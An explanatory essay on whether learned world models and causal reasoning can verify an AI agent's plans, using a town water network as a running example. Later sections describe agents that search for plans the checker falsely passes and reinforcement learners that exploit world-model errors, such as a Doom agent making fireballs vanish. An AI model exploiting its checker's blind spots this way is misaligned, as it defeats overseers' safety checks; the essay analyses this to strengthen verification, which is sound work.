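Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers. From lowest to highest, these are seeing (how often do bursts accompany an open valve?), doing (how often would bursts occur if someone set the valve to open?) and imagining (would yesterday's burst have happened if the valve had been open?). For a given system, a higher layer *collapses* into a lower one if every causal model that agrees with the system on all the lower-layer questions also agrees with it on all the higher-layer ones. The researchers prove that this almost never happens, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem.

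"Almost never" here means that a complete causal model drawn at random, from any smooth distribution over such models, has zero probability of having a collapse. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion with a different notion of size in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a topologist's term for a negligible set.

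Bareinboim and colleagues show that, whatever the system, observations alone never determine the effects of every possible action. The probability-zero exceptions concern only the step from doing to imagining, meaning from the effects of actions to what would have happened under a different action. A well-designed water network might be one of these exceptions, since probability zero doesn't mean impossible and engineers don't design networks at random, but observing it still wouldn't be enough to predict the effects of every new action.

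Their proof constructs a rival model, and one is easy to construct for the valve. In the rival, a single hidden cause determines the pressure, the valve position and whether a pipe bursts, all at once, with exactly the frequencies in the records. The rival therefore fits every record, including the pressure readings. But its valve has no effect on anything, so the burst rate is 3.2 per cent whether someone opens or closes it. No amount of logged data could distinguish the rival from the true model. Engineers would still reject it at once, because they know how a relief valve works.

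The theorem therefore shows that some causal questions need assumptions from outside the data. As Bareinboim and colleagues say, it does not prove that causal inference is impossible. These assumptions are often supplied by a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A question is *identifiable* if every model that fits both the diagram and the available data gives the same answer to it, a definition that *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) makes precise. If the diagram has no hidden common causes, every interventional question about actions with overlap is identifiable by adjustment or a similar formula. If it has hidden common causes, only some questions are identifiable, and Shpitser and Pearl (2008) worked out exactly which ones in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*.

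Researchers are still extending these methods. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) builds on a method for cases where the common cause is unmeasured but the action has its whole effect through a measured variable. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) addresses cases where models with the same diagram and the same data give different predictions about interventions. It narrows the set of admissible models so that more of their predictions match. But a diagram records only that the valve affects the pressure, not by how much, so engineers also have to know something about the mechanism itself to predict the effect of a novel action.

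### Running a pump in reverse

A case where the town has no records of the proposed action shows what that knowledge might be. Suppose a pump moves water from the east side of town to the west, and both sides normally have about the same pressure. One hot afternoon the east runs short, and the manager proposes running the pump in reverse to bring water back, which nobody has ever done. In the model, flow is proportional to the pump's speed, a good rule for forward speeds that fits years of readings. For a negative speed the model predicts a negative flow, so the checker concludes that water will reach the east and passes the plan.

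The town's pump, like most large water pumps, is centrifugal. A spinning wheel flings water outwards into a casing, and the water leaves through the outlet. If the wheel turns backwards, it still flings water outwards, so the pump keeps pushing water west, but more weakly. The east gets even shorter of water, and the plan is a false pass.

**Mechanisms that stay fixed.** A causal model can be used to predict the effects of new actions on the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) defines an intervention as replacing one variable's equation with a modified one, which may hold the variable constant or make it depend on other things in a new way. Under this definition, running the pump in reverse replaces the pump's equation and leaves those for the pipes, the tank and the customers unchanged. Once the engineers know how much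 water the pump moves in reverse, they can use the usual friction formula to calculate the pressure everywhere else. But the unchanged equations don't give that flow, which is the part the model got wrong.

The other mechanisms may not stay fixed either. If the manager found some other way to send water east, the reversed flow could stir up sediment that had settled over years of flow in one direction. A water-quality equation fitted to data from those years might then fail, even though the manager had changed only the direction of flow.

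### People who respond to the policy

Economists met a version of this problem in the 1970s, when governments used large statistical models to choose policies. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argued that the models' success in short-term forecasting was no evidence about what would happen under a new policy. In these models, next year's economy depended on this year's economy, the government's choices and a set of parameters assumed to be fixed. But the parameters summarise how people decide what to buy, make and charge, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. When the policy changes, people's expectations change, and so do the parameters.

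His best-known example concerns inflation and output. A producer who sees the price of her own goods rise can't tell whether demand for them has risen, in which case she should make more, or whether all prices are rising, in which case she shouldn't. She makes somewhat more, to be safe. Added up over all producers, this gives

output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where b is smaller when the general price level is less predictable, because producers then put more of any price rise down to inflation. Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect 2 per cent inflation. In years when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above trend. An economist who fits a line to such years finds a stable relationship and may advise a permanent 4 per cent inflation to gain 1 per cent of output every year. Once people expect 4 per cent, the gain is zero.

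Lucas noted that forecasters already coped with shifting parameters by refitting their equations and correcting them for recent errors. This kept their forecasts good for a few quarters, but it did not help them predict the effect of a policy nobody had tried. He also thought that parameters can sometimes shift quickly. If a government announces a temporary tax surcharge, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

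His remedy was to compare rules instead of one-off decisions. If the government announces a rule and people understand it, economists may be able to use past rules to learn how behaviour varies with the rule, and so predict the response to a new one. To forecast its citizens' response, a government therefore has to tell them what rule it will follow. How much the critique matters in a given case is an empirical question. Keynesian economists tested whether behaviour had shifted with policy in the 1970s, and generally explained that decade's unemployment and inflation in other ways.

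The critique applies to the model's equation for demand, because demand depends on what customers expect, but not to the friction formula. If the manager starts to reverse the pump whenever the east is short of water, people in the west may learn to fill their baths on hot mornings, and demand there will no longer follow the old pattern. Announcing the rule would help the engineers only if they had seen customers respond to similar rules before.

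### Borrowed results and known parts

The town may be able to use experimental results from elsewhere. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when this is legitimate, called *transportability*, in *External Validity* (2015) and other work. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether a result carries over. The simplest case again requires only weighting. Suppose another town has tested the relief valve by experiment, and its burst risks at each pressure are the same as here, but its pressure is high 40 per cent of the time. It will find a burst rate of 4.3 per cent under do(open). Instead of copying that figure, engineers here should weight the other town's risks at high and low pressure by how often each pressure occurs here, which gives 2.4 per cent.

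The best source of evidence on the reversed pump is probably the manufacturer, who may have run an identical pump backwards on a test bench. Those results should carry over well to the town, because how the pump moves water depends on its wheel and casing, which are the same in both places. A neighbouring town's experience of discoloured water would carry over less well, because it depends on the age of the pipes and what has settled in them. To correct for this, engineers would have to know which differences between the towns matter and measure them in both.

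It might also be possible to build the new action out of familiar ones. In general, though, data on one action at a time are not enough to predict the effect of several at once, as *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) shows with a counterexample. It has two on-off actions and a hidden condition that the outcome requires. In one model the outcome also requires both actions, while in the other it requires only the second. The models agree on all observational data and on every experiment with a single action, because whenever the hidden condition holds, the first action is on unless an experimenter turns it off, and turning it off also turns off the second. Only an experiment that holds the first action off and the second on can distinguish the models. In that experiment, the outcome never occurs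 in the model that requires both actions and, if each chance factor has a probability of one half, occurs a quarter of the time in the other.

Kekić and colleagues then prove that the combined effect is identifiable if each action contributes separately to the outcome and the contributions add up. Each contribution may be complicated and may have its own hidden common cause. The proof assumes unlimited data. On synthetic data, their method did about as well as models trained directly on combined actions.

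Whether effects add up can depend on which quantity the engineers look at. When the agent fills the tank at midday, the flow to the tank and the town's ordinary supply would each lower the pressure by 9 metres on their own. An additive model of pressure therefore predicts a loss of 18 metres for both together, but the true loss is 36. The flows do add up, so an engineer who adds them first and then applies the friction formula gets the right answer without having seen the two actions together.

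This doesn't justify the prediction about the pump, because the theorem also requires that the values of each action in the new combination already occur in the data, and backward speeds don't. Kekić and colleagues suggest that knowing the form of the equations can sometimes make up for such a gap. The town's engineers thought they knew the form when they assumed that flow is proportional to speed.

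### A record of first attempts, and experiments

Another approach is to check how well the model predicted the effects of past actions that were new at the time. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this idea to changes in systems built on language models. It pairs each past change's effect on an offline test score with its effect in real use. One pair shows little, since that change may have been unusual. Many pairs show how much the real effect varies for a given test result, and so how far to trust the test for the next change. The town could likewise log every action it takes for the first time, with the model's prediction and the outcome.

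This requires no knowledge of mechanisms, but it assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. The paper calls this its strongest assumption. If the town's past changes were all new pump schedules, the model's good record of predicting their effects would be weak evidence that it can predict the effect of running a pump backwards. The assumption is therefore hardest to defend for open-ended agents, which most need checking.

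The most direct way to find out what a pump does in reverse is to run it in reverse. Experiments work because the experimenter chooses the action, so its usual causes don't influence it. If the operators had set the relief valve by tossing a coin, their records would have shown burst rates of 2.4 and 6.8 per cent without any adjustment. Richens and Everitt have proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model, but the overseers would still need a causal model of their own.

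Experiments can be more exact in a simulator than in any real network. *Do-JEPA* (2026) trains a world model on pairs of runs that start from the same saved state with the same random numbers and differ in a single action. Any difference between the results is therefore the effect of that action in that state. But if the town's simulator contains the rule that flow is proportional to speed, running its simulated pump backwards will always confirm that rule. Finding out whether the rule holds in reverse requires a test on a real pump.

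The engineers could learn which way the water goes from a few minutes' run at low speed at three in the morning, with the east side isolated and a flow meter on the main. More runs at other speeds would give them the missing equation, and they could use the friction formula for the rest of the network. That is a much better use of experiments than testing the whole plan repeatedly, because the town would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a plan fails less than once in 10,000 times.

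The runs also carry some risk, and people have to approve them before the checker can judge them. Once the runs are done, reversing this pump is no longer a novel action, at least at the speeds and pressures the engineers tried. The manager's next idea may involve a mechanism that nobody has measured, which would require another experiment.

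## How well do learned world models predict behaviour they were not tested on?

A world model learned from data may predict new actions well in practice, even though a good fit to observations cannot guarantee it. Researchers have taken models that do well on familiar behaviour and tested them on different behaviour.

### Taxi routes with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on directions for driving through Manhattan. Each example gave a start and a destination, then a series of turns such as "north" or "east", and the networks learned to predict the next turn without being given a map. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random ones.

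Both then gave valid directions 99 per cent of the time for pairs of places that were not in their training data. Next, the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random possible turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
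|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Model trained on random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 entries, so with a 1 per cent chance of a forced detour at each entry, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that the model rarely recovered from even one detour.

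The random-route model was also about 17 times larger than the shortest-route model and learned from about 40 times as much data, which could explain some of its advantage. But a third model, as large as the random-route one, learned only near-shortest routes, from 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model. It did no better than the shortest-route model, with 3 per cent of its routes valid at a 10 per cent detour rate. The variety of the routes therefore probably explains most of the difference.

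An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, since nearly every next turn the models predicted was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a program can do well on such a test without tracking the state of the game. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

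Even the random-route model had not learned a correct map. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can be continued in the same ways, but the model treated such pairs alike only half the time. When the researchers drew a map from its directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. By Parker's standard, the model was still adequate for giving directions with occasional detours.

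Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games continued almost perfectly. Both experiments used small worlds with fixed rules, and every forced move was ordinary. They show that a model can fail when familiar actions lead to unfamiliar situations, but not how it would handle a new kind of action.

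### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts planets' orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then gave the model some further training on examples of gravitational force and tested it on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. It did badly. The formula that best described its predictions was different for each of five samples of solar systems, and in three of the five the force did not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the best formula was Newton's law every time.

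This experiment posed a new question about planets whose behaviour was unchanged, so it is only indirect evidence about new actions. It is still relevant because predicting the effect of an action, such as pushing a planet off course with a rocket, would require a force law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, their transformer learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to compute forces.

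Both versions predict undisturbed orbits, but the ellipse-fitting version should go wrong after a push from a rocket, because most of its record describes the old orbit. So the design of a model can matter as much as its fit to the data. The researchers could look for the right law inside the network because they already knew it. People who build models of customers or markets usually can't do this.

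### Robots in generated video

Roboticists have directly tested how well learned models handle changes of policy. A robot policy here is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Testing one on a real robot is slow, so researchers let it act inside a video model, which generates what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movement, and at the end someone judges whether the robot in the video completed the task.

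*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between correctly predicting which policies are better than others, how often each one succeeds, and what risks each one poses. A checker depends mainly on the last two. The town can use a ranking to find the safer of two pump schedules, but both may be unacceptable.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings. They compared eight versions of one policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box, in runs of eight seconds each. Across all their experiments, which included more than 1,600 real trials, they found that the model ranked the policies accurately.

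Other tests changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most and the soft toy the least. Comparing policies on unfamiliar objects was harder because all of the policies did badly.

Several teams have reported close agreement between actual success rates and those predicted by world models they built themselves (*PlayWorld*, 2026; *ProWorld*, 2026; *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, 2026; *PrimeSim*, 2026). The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the two rates, which is 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

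| Source | What the model had to compare | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | Policies of varied design, 20 real trials each | Real robots | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of a policy and a task | Real robots | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | Real robots | 0.98 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 policies, 300 runs each | A conventional simulator | 0.99 |

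*PlayWorld* comes closest to testing predictions of new behaviour. It trained a model on a robot playing by itself under a single policy, then used the model to evaluate quite different policies. The 0.98 in the table is easier to achieve than it looks, because the model received each policy's sequence of actions instead of letting the policy respond to the generated images. If those actions came from the real sessions, they would partly reveal what happened in them. For example, a second reach downward may indicate that the robot dropped a cup.

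An independent comparison gave much weaker results. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, using five policies. The models' correlations with the simulator results ranged from −0.31 to 0.60. Running the same policies in the simulator a second time gave a correlation of 0.94 with the first runs, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

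Different methods may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task and then averaged over tasks. *ProWorld* pooled policies and tasks, so a model could score well partly by predicting which tasks are hard. The choice of policies also matters. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states.

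### How often a policy succeeds

A world model can rank policies perfectly and still predict their success rates badly. If three policies succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time and the model predicts 5, 20 and 35 per cent, the correlation is 1, but the model underestimates the best policy's success rate by 45 percentage points.

In the Veo experiments, the predicted success rates were too low. More often, predicted success rates are too high. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two models and found that both made tasks easier for the policies than in reality, though with only five real runs for each policy and task. *MiraBench* (2026) tested 12 versions of world models on actions that should lead to failure, and the models often showed success anyway. Larger models and further training did not reliably fix this.

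These errors often arise when the robot touches something. According to *RoboWorld* (2026), generated scenes are usually stable until contact, after which an object may break up or change shape. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its baseline models showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. Training on counterfactuals, which are alternative outcomes under different actions, reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The remaining errors largely cancelled out, leaving an average bias of 0.4 points across all conditions. An evaluator who looked only at that average would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy for any one policy.

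Recordings of failures also help. In *ProWorld*, the line that best fits the results without failure data is

predicted success = 0.76 × real success + 18.4,

with both in per cent. A policy that really succeeds 10 per cent of the time would therefore get a predicted rate of about 26 per cent. With failure data the line is 0.82 × real success + 10.5, which gives about 19 per cent for the same policy.

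Engineers could use such a line in reverse to correct the model's predictions. This should work for a new policy if its errors resemble those of the policies used to fit the line. But the line moved when the training data changed, and the bias was the opposite in the Veo experiments, so a correction for one model can make another model's predictions worse. The bias can also depend on the policy, even within one model. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* followed the general trend but under-rated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

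### Dangerous behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used their model to look for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes with hazards and running a policy in them. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with scissors still inside. The researchers then staged both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

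This shows that the model can find real dangers before anyone is hurt. It doesn't measure how many dangers the model misses, because the researchers started with violations in the video and then checked whether they occurred in reality. To estimate how often a checker using the model would give a false pass, researchers would have to stage many scenes in which the real robot does something dangerous, regardless of what the model predicted, and count how often the model fails to show the danger. They could use props to stage scenes with hands and laptops, but staging a burst water main would be much harder.

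Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring misses, although they study failed tasks rather than injuries. In the simulator, they looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving or turning an object, that made a policy much less reliable. They kept 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 points, then measured the rates again with new runs so that luck in the first runs would not distort the comparison. Across the seven world models, 95 per cent of predictions understated the difference.

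In one case, a policy always succeeded with a bottle turned to one angle and always failed when the bottle was turned 20 degrees further. Four models predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. A checker that used any of these models could approve a plan just beyond the point where it stops being safe. When the models did predict failures, they often predicted them at the wrong stage of the task. In a block-sorting task, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 per cent of the reference runs. One model predicted this failure in 6 per cent of runs, and most of the failures it predicted happened when the robot set the block down.

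Such mistakes matter less if people use the model only to decide which real tests to run first. A false alarm then wastes some time, and the real tests may still catch a missed danger. If the model's verdict is final, its miss rate must be low across the plans it will receive, and confirming a handful of dangers with props cannot show that it is.

### Language models and software agents

The town's manager also writes code and negotiates contracts, which a video of pipes cannot represent. Researchers have begun to use language models as world models for agents that act through software. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes systems such as WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts what an action on a website would do, and the agent uses the prediction to plan. Developers can improve these predictions by training the model on records of agents'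 actions and their results.

Zhu warns that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long series of actions. A language model may reproduce how people usually describe a cancelled order but fail to predict what a particular shop's software does when an agent cancels the same order twice.

Some older evidence suggests that language models can solve a problem without keeping consistent track of its state. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it gave matching answers about which further statements were allowed only about a fifth of the time. An agent can likewise reach the same state in different ways, and a predictor with this fault would then give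 different forecasts for the same action. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study is more useful as a test design than as evidence about current models. Someone could bring a website to the same state by two routes, ask the model each time to predict the effect of the same click, and compare both answers with what the site does.

### From tested to untested actions

A new policy may use only familiar actions. The policies in *PlayWorld* were new to the model, but they moved the same kind of arm and touched objects in ways that the robot's play may well have covered. Similarly, the training data for the taxi model trained on random routes included many unusual turns before the model was tested on forced detours. These results support trusting a model on a new policy when varied training data cover the policy's actions and the states they lead to. In the water network, a new order of familiar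 pump schedules might meet this condition, but the reversed pump would not.

Variety alone isn't enough, however. In *PlayWorld*, training on recordings of people playing with the robot gave the worst predictions, possibly because the recordings didn't resemble what the policies did. Builders therefore need some idea of what the agent will do before they can collect the right data, and for an open-ended agent they have only a rough idea.

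One way to test whether a learned world model can predict unfamiliar behaviour is to withhold a whole kind of action from its training data. For example, a town's engineers might remove every record of filling the water tank at midday, train the model on the rest, and see whether it predicts the drop in pressure. If they repeated this with other kinds of action, they would learn how far the model's accuracy extends beyond its data. The results would still be weak evidence about an action unlike any they had withheld.

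These tests are also far less precise than a checker needs. The model in *PrimeSim* was wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average, one of the smallest errors in this work. The specification for the water network allows a failure probability of 0.01 per cent, which is 280 times smaller.

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the policies without regard to where the model was wrong. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy trained or selected inside a world model may come to exploit the model's errors. The model's accuracy on other policies would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on that one.

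## What changes when the agent searches for plans that pass the check?

Engineers measure how often a checker is wrong by trying it on a sample of plans, such as the operators' past schedules. But an agent that searches for a plan may consider thousands, discard those the checker would reject, and propose whichever of the rest looks best.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 plans that pass is a false pass. If the agent considers N independent passing plans, the chance that at least one of them is a false pass is

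1 − 0.9999ᴺ,

which is 1 per cent for 100 plans, 63 per cent for 10,000 and 99 per cent for 50,000.

Finding a false pass does no harm unless the agent proposes it. If the agent picked at random among the passing plans, it would choose a false pass only once in 10,000 times, however many plans it considered. But agents usually pick the plan with the highest predicted reward, and false passes may well score highly. Staying within a safety limit usually reduces the reward, so a plan that breaks the limit in reality but not in the model tends to have a higher predicted reward.

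For example, suppose the checker's error rate on sampled plans is one in 10,000. Suppose also that the model predicts savings that average £1,000 a day for sound plans and £1,300 for false passes, with a standard deviation of £100 in both cases. About one plan in 21,000 has predicted savings above £1,400, and a third of those plans are false passes. Among plans with predicted savings above £1,500, 89 per cent are false passes.

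The town could limit how many plans the agent considers. At 100 plans a day, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a false pass on any one day, but a 97 per cent chance over a year. The limit is also hard to enforce if the agent can compare plans internally before submitting any.

### The optimizer's curse

Search causes trouble even when the model's errors are unrelated to reward. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when several options have unbiased value estimates, the option with the highest estimate should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate on average.

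*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate exceeds A's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's true value. B's excess averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so A's excess averages zero or more.

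The effect is largest when all the options are equally good. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the highest of ten by 1.54, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5.

In the water network, suppose that 100 plans would each actually let the pressure fall to 18 metres, below the limit of 20, and that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres. Each plan has a 16 per cent chance of passing, so at least one of the 100 is almost certain to pass. The highest predicted minimum among them is about 23 metres on average.

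The optimizer's curse weakens when some options really are better than others, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they first reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. The curse also weakens when plans share the same errors. If the model overstates the pressure by 2 metres for every plan, choosing among plans does not increase the error, although the 2-metre bias remains.

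Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards what people would have expected before the analysis. Suppose the true minimum pressures of such plans average 18 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The engineers should then move each prediction four-fifths of the way to 18, so a prediction of 23 metres becomes 19 and the plan fails. This removes the curse if the assumed distributions are right, but Ben-Haim asks where people would get them. If nobody has tried a kind of plan, they have no record of how such plans turn out.

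A safety margin is a simpler remedy, and it works surprisingly well because the overrating grows slowly as the agent searches more plans. The overrating is about 3.9 standard deviations for 10,000 plans and 4.9 for a million. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, a margin of 12 metres would stop nearly all plans of this kind, even after a search of a million. But this depends on the errors being normally distributed. The fast-closing valves caused a surge of 102 metres that the model left out, and no practical margin would cover an error that large.

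### Errors at the steps the agent takes

The agent's choices also affect the rule that Dalrymple and colleagues give for extending a guarantee from the model to the world. If the chance that the model is wrong at any one step is at most ε, the guaranteed probability of safety over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, which is about three and a half days in the water network, that probability is only 0.37.

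Suppose the engineers took that value of ε from the operators' logs, where the model was wrong at every step when someone was filling the tank at midday and right at all the others. Those midday steps made up 0.1 per cent of the logs. If the agent's plan fills the tank at midday even once, the model is certain to be wrong at that step, and the rule no longer gives any assurance.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a world model to testing alone partly because powerful AI will itself create situations unlike those in the tests. But if the world model's error rate is measured by testing, it has the same weakness.

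The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, allows a more exact statement. Let d(s, a) be the model's error for action a in state s, measured as the largest gap between the predicted and the real probability of any set of next states. If d(s, a) is at most δ for every state and action, then the predicted and the real probability that a plan fails within n steps differ by at most

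1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is never more than nδ.

This guarantee holds however much the agent searches, but δ has to bound the worst error anywhere, including for actions that nobody has tried.

If the engineers know only an average error, they can use another form of the lemma. The gap between the two failure probabilities is at most the sum of d(s, a) over the n steps, averaged over the states and actions that really occur under the agent's plan. The logs give an average over the operators' steps instead. To use it, the engineers need a coverage factor C, chosen so that no kind of step is more than C times as common under the agent's plan as in the logs. The gap is then at most

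n × C × (average error in the logs).

Suppose the average error is one in ten million. For a day of 288 steps that resemble the operators' (C = 1), the gap is at most 0.003 per cent, well below the 0.01 per cent the specification allows. If the agent takes some kinds of step 100 times as often as the operators did, the bound rises to 0.29 per cent. If it takes an action that never appears in the logs, no finite C exists, so the logs can't be used to bound the gap.

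### Agents that exploit their world models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Researchers often save time by letting the agent practise inside a learned world model, and they have seen agents learn behaviour that earns a high reward only because the model is wrong. They call this *model exploitation*.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported an early example. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a level of the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. It trained entirely inside a model that had learned from recordings of random play. A "temperature" setting controlled how random the model's predictions were.

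| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so training at the two lowest settings was no better than random movement. In early experiments, the agent had found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. More randomness made these tricks unreliable, but the researchers had to test the agent in the real game to find the best setting, because the worst setting produced the highest scores inside the model.

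The problem persists in newer models. *RENEW* (2026) still describes exploitation as the central vulnerability of learning inside a model, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is hard to avoid in principle. It calls a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. If a system has finitely many states and actions and the agent can vary its policy continuously, any model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking is exploitable, except in trivial cases where every policy has the same value. This remains true if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

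The theorem covers tiny misrankings as well as disastrous ones, and it doesn't show that a search will find them. It also doesn't apply to a short list of policies such as the scheduler's five, which an imperfect model may rank correctly. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before large misrankings become possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the designers tolerate misrankings worth up to one step's full reward. The safe planning horizon is then

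H = 1 + 1/√δ,

where δ is the worst error over all states and actions, as in the simulation lemma. With δ at one in 10,000, the horizon is 101 steps, or a little over eight hours in the water network. For a full day, δ would have to be about one in 82,000. Doubling the horizon takes roughly four times the accuracy, because a longer plan has more chances to go wrong and more reward to lose afterwards.

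Planning only a short way ahead may keep some agents from exploiting errors in their world models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts its actions to maximise predicted reward. On one simulated task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, its predicted and actual rewards differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers think this is probably because the agent looks only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. This is encouraging for tasks in which the next step can correct a mistake, but a new plan can't undo damage such as a burst water main. Other researchers penalise plans that rely on uncertain predictions, which helps if the model's errors occur where its uncertainty is high.

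### Asking too many questions of the same data

Search can make test results misleading even if the model of the pipes is perfect. Suppose the only uncertainty is how much water people will use, and the checker estimates a plan's failure rate by testing it against past daily demand records. If the engineers choose one plan in advance, a standard bound shows that about 740 independent days are enough to estimate its failure rate to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If they choose 10,000 plans in advance, about 2,600 days are enough for all of them at once.

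This breaks down when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, which is called *adaptive data analysis*. Suppose half of all days have high demand, and the agent wants to predict which ones. It invents 1,000 meaningless rules, such as one based on whether the last digit of the morning's tank reading is odd, and asks how often each was right on the same 1,000 recorded days. Then it reverses every rule that was right less than half the time and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Although the answer for each separate rule was close to its true accuracy of half, the combined rule will be right on about 79 per cent of the recorded days but only half of future days.

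In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues worked out how much data various methods need to answer m questions of this kind. The table shows how the amount grows, with smaller factors left out.

| When the analyst chooses the questions | How the answers are produced | Data needed grows with |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Plain averages over the same data | log m |
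| Each after seeing earlier answers | Fresh data for every question | m |
| Each after seeing earlier answers | Averages with random noise added | √m |
| In r rounds, each after seeing the last round's answers | A method that detects when a round has misled the analyst | r log m |

Fresh test data is the standard remedy, but 10,000 plans would require about 26 million days of records. Adding noise requires far less data. The noise ensures that changing any one record would barely affect the answers, a property called *differential privacy*. The agent can still learn how demand usually behaves, but learns little about the quirks of the recorded days.

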